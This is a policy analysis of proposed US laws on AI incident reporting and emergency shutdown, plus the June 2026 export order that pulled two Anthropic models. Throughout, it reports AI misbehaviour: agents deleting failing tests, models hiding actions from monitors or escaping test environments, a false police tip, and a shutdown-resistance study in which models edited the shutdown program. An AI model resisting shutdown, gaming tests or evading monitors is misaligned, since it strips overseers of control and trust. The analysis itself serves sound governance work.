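| Bill | Normal deadline | When the clock starts | Who receives the report | Urgent cases | Maximum fine per day |
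|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 72 hours | Developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred | Under Secretary of Commerce | 24 hours to law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | 7 days | Developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity has occurred | Commerce Secretary | Faster, on a schedule the Secretary sets | $2 million |
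| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | 15 days | Company becomes aware of the incident | Homeland Security Secretary | No separate deadline | $2 million |

According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on LessWrong, the June draft of the Great American AI Act also gave developers 15 days to report, and its sponsors cut this to 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act. A report written that quickly may contain little. Engineers might know, for example, that a model had escaped its test environment but not how. The FRONTIER Act requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless the Under Secretary requires more by regulation. The developer could amend the report later.

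The Kill Switch Act's two-week reporting deadline is odd because the bill also gives Homeland Security the power to issue emergency orders. A company could legally wait the full two weeks to report an incident that would justify an order, so officials might have to rely on the victim to tell them.

The bills also differ in how they treat incidents during tests. The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens within red-teaming or other structured testing. Moran's bill excludes attempts to evade control only if a test was designed to provoke them, the model is not in public use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in public use. The FRONTIER Act has a similar exception for deception but none for loss of control, which it does not define. The essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* takes the phrase to include any escape from a test environment and recommends adding a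 definition.

Definitions like this can take years to settle. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents they had to report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The White House has not waited for Congress to require disclosure. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 its new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for doing so. But developers who ignore a White House demand can be fined only if an existing statute allows it.

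### What officials could do with a report

Under Moran's bill, Commerce could demand a company's documents and share them with intelligence agencies and the police, but it could not order the company to stop using a model. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said in Moran's announcement that the bill would give the government "a reliable window" into dangerous models without dictating how companies innovate. The limits on Commerce's power make the bill easier for Republicans who dislike regulation to support.

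The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers, but reports would go to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but would not have to pass any of them on. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the Secretary would also have no duty to act on the reports.

Reports are most useful when officials can compare them. If four companies reported that agents had escaped through the same kind of flaw, Commerce could warn a fifth. Hoefer argues that collected reports would show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. But none of the three bills requires the government to share these lessons with other developers, and strict confidentiality might discourage officials from doing so.

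A fall in the number of reports could also be misleading. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that a company under pressure to have fewer incidents could train its models to behave better, or accidentally train them to misbehave only when nobody is watching. Reports would fall in both cases.

### Incidents that the developer misses

All three deadlines start when the company learns of an incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard about it in early October, according to Hoefer. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Even if the incident had qualified under Moran's bill, Anthropic could have reported it in early October and met the seven-day deadline.

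That report would have gone to Commerce rather than the police. None of the three bills requires a developer to tell every outside person or organisation affected by an incident. The FRONTIER Act's 24-hour duty to inform law enforcement would have helped here only if the false tip had created an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A company that monitors its models carelessly will also find fewer incidents to report than a careful one. The October guidance recommends keeping tamper-resistant logs and investigating the root cause of each incident, but companies don't have to follow it. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to requiring better detection, because large developers must explain in their frameworks how they identify incidents. Congress could go further by requiring every covered developer to keep logs of what its models do.

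### Why a company might keep quiet

A good incident report describes what the company did wrong. It might show that engineers knew about a weakness for weeks before an accident. Hoefer notes that this would help anyone trying to prevent the next accident, but also a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company that expects to be sued may ask its lawyers to write the report and leave out anything the law does not clearly require.

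Aviation regulators dealt with this problem by protecting people who report their mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Moran's limits on the use of reports apply the same idea, although his bill makes reporting compulsory.

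The other bills offer less protection. The Kill Switch Act exempts non-public information from freedom of information laws but does not prevent a court from admitting a report as evidence. The FRONTIER Act's exemption covers material from the licensed verifiers and does not mention incident reports, although existing exemptions for confidential business information would cover parts of them. State attorneys general could also ask for the reports, and the bill does not stop them from using one as a lead in a consumer protection case.

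Reports under Moran's bill would be confidential and protected, so someone harmed by a model could not use one to prove the harm and might never learn that it existed. It may also be hard to keep companies anonymous in a summary for Congress, because so few build frontier models.

Another way to encourage candour is to make reporting voluntary. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a national hub where companies could report failures and security breaches. H.R. 9333, a 2026 House bill, would have NIST run a voluntary programme for collecting reports of flaws and other failures (House Science Committee, *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*). This could work well for ordinary software flaws, which companies often want help fixing, but it would work less well for incidents serious enough to delay a product, which companies have the most reason to hide.

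### Whistleblowers and subpoenas

Fines deter a company from hiding an incident only if someone is likely to find out. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $150 million in lawsuits and delayed sales. If it stayed silent and broke Moran's rules for 100 days, the maximum fine would be $200 million. With a one in five chance of getting caught, the expected fine would be $40 million, so silence would be cheaper. With a four in five chance, the expected fine would be $160 million, so reporting would be cheaper.

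Employees could raise that chance more than almost anyone else, because they often know about an incident before the government does. In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An incident reporting law would partly solve this by making it illegal to conceal certain events.

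Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report either a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology or a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator or Congress. An employee punished for reporting could win reinstatement and double back pay, and an employment contract could not waive these rights.

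Obernolte and Lieu introduced the House version. The June draft of the Great American AI Act also had whistleblower protections, but the FRONTIER Act, Moran's bill and the Kill Switch Act have none. Their sponsors may have expected Grassley's bill to cover the issue. Under the FRONTIER Act, an employee could send the Under Secretary a confidential report as a member of the public, but the Under Secretary would not have to read it, and an employer that found out could fire the employee.

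Investigators also need a way to check what a company tells them. Moran's bill and the Kill Switch Act provide subpoenas, but the FRONTIER Act does not. After an incident at a very large developer, however, the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment and obtain the verifier's supporting material. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* therefore overstates the gap when it claims that the act gives the government no power to investigate at all. For smaller frontier developers, the office would depend mostly on what the company chose to tell it.

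The essay compares this with the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can compel witnesses to testify. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, copied part of that model. In 2024 it published a detailed investigation of a breach at Microsoft. However, it had no subpoena power and existed only by executive decision. The Trump administration dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating another breach.

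## Emergency shutdown: what the bills require and how an order would run

After an incident, officials may want a company to stop a model while thousands of customers are using it. If the model runs on servers the company controls, engineers can refuse new requests, end running tasks, cancel the passwords that let the model reach other systems, or remove the weights from the servers. The AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to be able to take these steps and lets the government order it to take them.

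### Where the idea came from

Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams described the options in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer places on a released model to contain a danger it missed before release. The mildest corrections block particular users or limit how often people can use the model. A developer can also remove a capability, forbid certain uses or, as a last resort, take the model offline.

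The milder options matter because other companies build services on these models. A developer that can only do nothing or switch everything off will probably hesitate. O'Brien and his colleagues, drawing on how companies respond to cyberattacks, recommended that developers plan corrections in advance and reserve the right in customer contracts to make them. They limited their advice to models whose developers control access, since nobody can enforce such restrictions on published weights.

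In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that included a shutdown requirement. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy and modified version under the developer's control. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had narrowed the requirement because open-source developers feared that an earlier draft would make them responsible for copies on other people's computers.

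SB 1047 would also have required developers to document when they would shut a model down and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. Cloud companies would have needed a way to cut off customers with enough computing power to train a covered model. State officials could not have ordered a shutdown, but the attorney general could have asked a court for one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it selected models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings.

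Under the Center for AI Policy's model legislation of April 2024, officials could have ordered developers to stop work in an emergency and, if necessary, taken control of equipment. The AI Kill Switch Act combines a duty like California's with a narrower emergency power, and it borrows the term "deployment corrections".

### What companies would have to be able to do

H.R. 9917 would give the Homeland Security Secretary 90 days after enactment to issue a rule on shutdown capability. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's cyber-defence agency. Under the text that Lieu's office prepared for the U.S. House of Representatives, each covered company would need the technical ability to:

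- stop inference, the process of running a trained model to produce answers or actions;
- end users' access to the model;
- suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky;
- shut the model down.

H.R. 9917 does not explain how shutting a model down differs from stopping inference. Shutting down could mean removing the model from the servers, or it could include stopping further training. California's bill explicitly mentioned training. A company covered by H.R. 9917 could argue that it only needs a way to stop the models it is already running, and that it may keep training the next one during an emergency.

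A user can count as risky for breaking the company's terms of service, even without breaking the law. The Secretary could therefore single out such a user, but could order a suspension only as a proportionate response to a covered incident.

Most of the milder corrections are optional. The Secretary must "consider" requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, reduce its computing power, disable one of its capabilities, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version, but need not require any of these. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the ability to slow a model as a requirement, which the bill does not guarantee. Moving customers to an earlier version will often do much less harm than cutting them off, so Congress might do better to require that capability.

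The bill does not require companies to practise a shutdown, though the Secretary could probably add drills by rule. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down, so companies might have to build the shutdown capability about three months before they saw those standards.

Stopping a model does not necessarily stop everything it has started. An AI agent can write an ordinary computer program, start it on a rented server and leave it running. After a shutdown, the agent could not send the program new instructions, but the program would continue until somebody found and stopped it. Engineers would need good records of the agent's actions to know where to look.

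### What counts as a covered incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after a covered incident, which must happen outside red-teaming or other structured testing. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
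- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only unintended conduct must cause harm to qualify. The sabotage clause does not specify who commits the sabotage, so it could also apply to an employee or a hacker who disabled the switch.

The bill's examples of loss of control include a model that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, changes its safety restrictions without permission, subverts a monitor or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Its general definition of loss of control is very broad. Programming agents, for example, sometimes delete a test that their code fails so that the code appears to work. Such an agent is arguably pursuing a goal that its operator did not intend, and it may also be hiding an action from a monitoring system. Read literally, the bill would make this a covered incident.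 A company with millions of users might have many such incidents every day and would have to report each one to Homeland Security.

The bill's definition of "loss of control" does not require serious danger, though a court might read the term more narrowly. Supporters describe the bill differently. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that also supported Romney's bill, MacKenzie describes a federal power to require a shutdown "in the face of catastrophic risks". Under the bill's text, the main protection against a drastic response to a small failure is that the order must be proportionate.

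### How an order would run

Suppose a model that runs customer service for several banks starts altering the logs that its developer uses to monitor it. The developer notices but thinks it can fix the problem without taking the model offline. Homeland Security disagrees. The process would run as follows:

1. The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, then determines that a covered incident has occurred. Neither of the other officials can veto the decision.
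2. The Secretary orders the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This could mean suspending one account or shutting down the whole model.
3. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model's weights and telemetry (the records of how the system has been operating), tells operators and users how the order might affect them, and confirms to the Secretary that it has complied.
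4. CISA checks this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The Secretary also reports the order to Congress, with no set deadline.
5. Within 48 hours of the order, the company may ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime.
6. The Secretary has five days to answer. If no answer comes, the request fails.
7. Within 60 days of the order, the company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review it.

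The bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's determination and does not require the Secretary to give written reasons when issuing the order. The later report to Congress must include information about the determination, but the company might need the reasons much sooner to prepare its challenge.

An order must also be proportionate to the incident, but there is no separate requirement to weigh the harm from stopping the model. The Secretary must consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure when writing the capability rule, but no clause requires this when issuing an order. In the example, the banks could lose their customer service overnight, although a sensible Secretary would presumably ask about that first.

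Preserving the weights lets the company restart the model if the order was a mistake and lets investigators study what went wrong. It also seems to rule out deleting the model in an emergency, which could be a problem if thieves had access to the servers and the company could not secure the weights in time.

The deadlines for reconsideration in H.R. 9917 match those in federal aviation law. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends an airline's or pilot's certificate in an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must decide within five days and can pause the suspension. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary who issued the order would instead decide whether to keep it.

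A company could go straight to court, since the bill does not require it to ask for reconsideration first. That might be faster, because federal courts have often declined to review an order while the same party is asking the agency to reconsider it. The D.C. Circuit could pause the order under its general powers, but judges would probably hesitate to let a company restart a model that the government had just called dangerous. The bill would give the banks and other customers no right to ask for reconsideration or review.

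### Acting early and knowing when to stop

The Secretary can issue an order only if an incident "has occurred". The clause on graduated measures refers to "evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident", but it concerns which kinds of capability the Secretary should consider requiring companies to have. It doesn't allow the Secretary to order a company to use those capabilities when there is only a risk.

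The Secretary could still act before anyone died, because sabotaging a shutdown or hiding from a monitor counts as an incident in itself. The gap mainly concerns dangerous abilities. If a model reliably helped users break into hospital networks when they asked, but hid nothing and did not resist its operator, the Secretary would have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage unless the model's conduct met the definition of loss of control.

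Lieu's office says in its release that the bill addresses both the break-in at Hugging Face and the hacking abilities that led the Commerce Department to use an export law against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. But under the bill, a strong ability to hack is not by itself a covered incident. Congress could close this gap by allowing a temporary order when officials have evidence of a credible risk, and a longer one only after an incident.

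The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. A long order may sometimes be justified. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes and did not let it fly again until November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and the agency had approved new pilot training. Under a 60-day limit, the grounding would have ended long before the repair was ready.

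But AI companies replace their leading models much faster than Boeing replaces its aircraft, so a 20-month suspension could end a model's commercial life. A company that fixed its model on day 70 would already have missed the deadline for challenging the original order. It could ask the Secretary to lift the order and perhaps sue over a refusal, but the bill provides no procedure for either.

### The Commerce Department's order

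The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order when a catastrophic risk is imminent, without waiting for an incident. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, an order could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. Officials could therefore stop a training run or a model that only the company's researchers use, which H.R. 9917 might not allow.

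The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger left no time. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. If a final order followed a provisional one immediately, the model could be offline for 135 days before the Secretary had to renew the order.

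Each order would have to state its basis, its restrictions and what the company must do to have it lifted. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the company had met those conditions or the risk had passed. The company could seek an expedited administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The company could then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Congress would receive a copy of every order and a twice-yearly report on the use of the power.

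These protections are much stronger than those in H.R. 9917, but the trigger may be easier to meet than it sounds. The summary defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. A model that creates such a risk today could pose a "present" risk even if nobody expects a disaster for years. A court would probably require some urgency, since "imminent" would otherwise add very little. The sponsors could remove the ambiguity by requiring the harm itself to be imminent.

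The bill would also make this section the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both House bills unchanged, Homeland Security could still act against a model that hid its actions but posed no such risk. If the same model put hundreds of lives at imminent risk, its developer could argue that only Commerce had the power to stop it. Homeland Security's authority would then be weakest in the most serious cases, so Congress would need to specify which department takes charge.

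The summary does not list a separate duty to maintain a shutdown capability. Large developers must cover incident response in their safety frameworks, but a smaller frontier developer could receive an order without having been required to prepare for one.

### A switch that only the company controls

In September 2026, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their systems, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy said on the Senate floor that the rule would apply to anyone who sells "an advanced AI model" in the United States. The company would decide when to use the switch.

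Leaving the decision with the company has advantages. Its engineers will usually learn of a problem first, and they can often restrict the model within minutes. No official could use the switch to punish a company for its politics or favour a competitor. Kennedy's main fear is a model that improves itself until people can no longer control it, and in that situation the company would not have to wait for a cabinet secretary to consult two colleagues.

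But the company also has the most to lose from a shutdown. It would lose sales, annoy customers and perhaps strengthen a lawsuit against it by admitting that the model was dangerous. On Kennedy's account, a company could build a good switch and then decide not to use it. The mandate would still have some value, because an existing switch would make it easier to carry out a court order or another emergency law.

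Kennedy's public description also leaves "advanced" undefined. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who blocked the bill, warned that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". His objection is reasonable against a broad mandate but much weaker against H.R. 9917, whose spending and revenue thresholds would exclude almost all medical software.

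**Three approaches to emergency shutdown**

| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AI Emergency Button Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | The company |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | The company's judgement |
| Activities an order could stop | Use of the model; training not mentioned | Development, deployment and internal use | No government order |
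| Separate duty to have a switch | Yes | No | Yes |
| First challenge | Reconsideration by the same Secretary | Expedited hearing, with the burden on the Secretary | No government order |
| Court | D.C. Circuit | District court in Washington, then D.C. Circuit | No government order |
| Expiry | None | 45 days (provisional) or 90 days (final, renewable) | No government order |

### What it would cost to disobey

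A company that defied an emergency order under H.R. 9917 could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. The FRONTIER Act's maximum is $10 million per violation per day.

These sums would affect companies very differently. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. A fine of $20 million would be about 11% of that. A company at the bill's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would take in $1.37 million a day, and the same fine would be more than 14 times that.

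**Maximum daily fines compared with revenue**

| Annual revenue | Average revenue per day | $20 million fine (H.R. 9917) | $10 million fine (FRONTIER Act, one violation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | $178 million | 11% of daily revenue | 6% |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | 100% | 50% |
| $500 million | $1.37 million | 1,460% | 730% |

If a model brings in more than $7.3 billion a year, shutting it down loses the company more revenue each day than the maximum fine under H.R. 9917. Lost profit is a better measure than lost revenue, because the company also saves the cost of running the model. If half the revenue were left after running costs, defying the order would cost less than obeying it once the model brought in more than $14.6 billion a year. The fine is therefore weakest against the companies with the most profitable models.

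Congress could instead set the maximum fine as a share of revenue. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, that is $1.95 billion, or about what the maximum daily fine under H.R. 9917 would total over 98 days.

A court order would probably matter more than the fine. Fines would come too late to end an emergency, because under H.R. 9917 the Secretary can impose them only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The Secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that ignored a judge's order to shut down a model would be in contempt of court. The FRONTIER Act also makes wilful violations a crime, which would give executives a personal reason to obey.

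The bill also makes an odd exception for violations caused by a "technical defect", which don't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The clause is probably meant for minor errors in reports, but it applies to the whole section. If a company received an order and its switch failed because of a software fault, it could argue that it had 30 days to repair the fault without penalty, avoiding up to $600 million in fines. The exception should not cover emergency orders, because the bill is supposed to prevent shutdown mechanisms from failing.

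### Why supporters want a mandate

Companies can already switch off the models on their own servers, and do so whenever they retire one. The case for a mandate is that this may become harder as agents gain access to more accounts and more businesses depend on them. A company rushing to release a product might put off the work of keeping it easy to stop. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in the press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office that companies should never deploy advanced models "without a reliable off switch".

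The Alliance for Secure AI wants Congress to settle the question before a crisis. Without a dedicated law, officials responding to a serious incident would have to look for a power in statutes written for other purposes, as Commerce did with its export law. A dedicated law could set out in advance who may give an order and how companies can challenge it. Even someone who distrusts the government might prefer such a law to improvisation if the limits on the new power were clear.

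Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network thinks the bill would also help the industry. He compares shutdown controls to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster, and predicts that developers with good controls will win more customers. If he is right, developers would have a commercial reason to build the controls even without a law. The stronger argument for a legal duty is that a company has much less reason to pay for a switch that mainly protects non-customers whose computers its agent might attack.

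The release also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The result shows that the idea is popular, but not whether voters would prefer Kennedy's company-held switch or an order from Homeland Security. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would trigger a switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 at least names the official, but its definition of loss of control leaves much doubt about when that official should act.

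Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, considers the bill only a first step. He told Lieu's office that more work was needed on the risk of human extinction. A shutdown power is useful only while people can still detect and stop a dangerous model, so campaigners like Leahy also want limits on what companies build.

### Would a switch work?

A capable model might try to prevent its own shutdown. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that models could copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and notes that people have already caught models trying all three.

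Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested whether models would allow themselves to be shut down in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that a program would shut down their computer before they had finished. Several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with the shutdown program to complete the task, even when instructed not to. In one version of the experiment, a model did so in 97% of trials.

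The models in the experiment could edit the shutdown program, so the result is less alarming for a well-designed switch than it first appears. A company can put the controls on a separate system that the model cannot reach, as a factory puts an emergency stop outside the machine's own software. The experiment is good evidence that companies need to do this and should test it. H.R. 9917 requires a shutdown capability but does not require it to be separate from the model. The Secretary could add that requirement by rule.

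Separation would not help if the model had already copied its weights to somebody else's computer, because the copy would keep running after the company shut down its own servers. The government would then have to find the other computer and persuade or compel its owner to act, and H.R. 9917 would not apply to most such owners. Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC on 6 August that Congress should pass the bill in 2026 because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Closed weights are those a company keeps to itself, and they are the kind a shutdown order can control.

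The German broadcaster DW points out that the bill would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Homeland Security could inspect a company's systems, but it would have no shutdown switch of its own. A government-held switch would avoid this problem, but hackers who broke into it could turn off every major AI service at once.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill immediately to solve a cyber intrusion. He is probably right about an attack that lasts a few hours, because CISA would have to learn of it, investigate and consult two other departments. The company would nearly always have to be the first to try to stop the model. An order would be more useful when the company wanted to keep a model running despite evidence that it was dangerous, as in the example of the banks.

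### Safety, innovation and political power

Thierer also fears that a mandate could make companies less careful, because they might do only the minimum the government requires, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". This sometimes happens with detailed technical standards, since companies can see exactly how little they have to do. The effect should be smaller here, because the ability to stop a model is only one part of making it safe and companies would still have their other reasons to prevent accidents. The risk would grow if customers took compliance with the CISA standards as proof that a model was safe.

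Reason compares H.R. 9917 with American drone rules, which imposed years of approvals and paperwork and, in the magazine's view, held back the industry. The comparison would suit a licensing law better, because H.R. 9917 does not require approval before release. A company that already runs its model on its own servers should also be able to build most of the required controls cheaply. The bill would hinder innovation mainly by creating uncertainty, since a business might hesitate to rely on a model that one official could switch off indefinitely.

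The magazine's charge that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction" to the Hugging Face incident is weaker, because the sponsors had a full draft before OpenAI told the public about the incident. OpenAI disclosed it on a Tuesday, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, a news story reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days later, on 23 July. But the posted draft is stamped 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, and the file also contains a time stamp of 25 June. Moran also introduced his incident reporting bill in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The sponsors did clearly use the incident to promote the shutdown bill.

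Paul objects that Congress has not done enough work on the subject. He told reporters that senators would be "crazy" to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He wanted lawmakers to hear from people in the industry first, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy rejected the proposal because another study could delay action, Anews reports. Hearings could still be useful, for example to ask engineers which failures deserve an emergency order and how long a safe restart takes.

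Thierer's most serious warning is that the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a dangerous system. Under H.R. 9917, a Secretary who wanted to pressure a company could probably find a covered incident at almost any large developer, because the definition of loss of control includes such minor failures. The threat of an order could be enough to change the company's behaviour, and no court would review a threat made in private. An order without an expiry date would make the threat more powerful. Congress could reduce this danger, and still let the Secretary act on the first day, by requiring serious harm or a credible risk of it, written reasons, and an expiry date like those in the FRONTIER Act.

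## Emergency powers the government already has, and their legal limits

The government can already force some AI models offline. In June 2026, almost six weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide. The letter relied on export law, and no court decided whether it was legal.

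### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company offered it only to selected organisations. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to block that kind of work. According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Amazon then reported a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards.

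Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter did not mention American customers or the company's other models.

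The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials can impose such controls by privately informing a single company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular foreign buyers, but had never sent one this broad.

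The letter contained few facts. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, says the letter cited the risk of foreign military use, but that is simply the legal test. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally, and that the company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

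According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off Americans as well because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The order caused the suspension but did not require a worldwide shutdown. A company that already verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans that evening.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had also promised to look for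 security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

### Is using a model an export?

When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a server and only the answer crosses the border. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce's published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of software as an export. The Remote Access Security Act, now in Congress, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power. The regulation on military intelligence also applies only to particular countries, while the letter covered citizens of every foreign country, including allies.

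Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

Legion LegalTech, an American company whose platform was built on Fable 5, sued to overturn the order, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Its case would have been difficult because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge a federal agency. Legion would have had to show that Lutnick had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution. It dropped the suit once the controls ended, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from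 Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

Even if a court upheld the order, export law would be an unreliable way to stop a dangerous model because it controls only who receives a technology. If a company's American staff were testing a model that began breaking into other companies' computers, a rule against giving foreigners access would not require them to stop the test. A shutdown statute would let the government stop the model regardless of the user's nationality.

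It could also set out a fairer procedure. On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would persuade him to lift the order (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The signatories included Obernolte and Scott Franklin, whose FRONTIER Act would normally require notice and would make the Commerce Secretary state the conditions for lifting an order. Lieu also signed, but his bill requires neither.

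### Three older emergency laws

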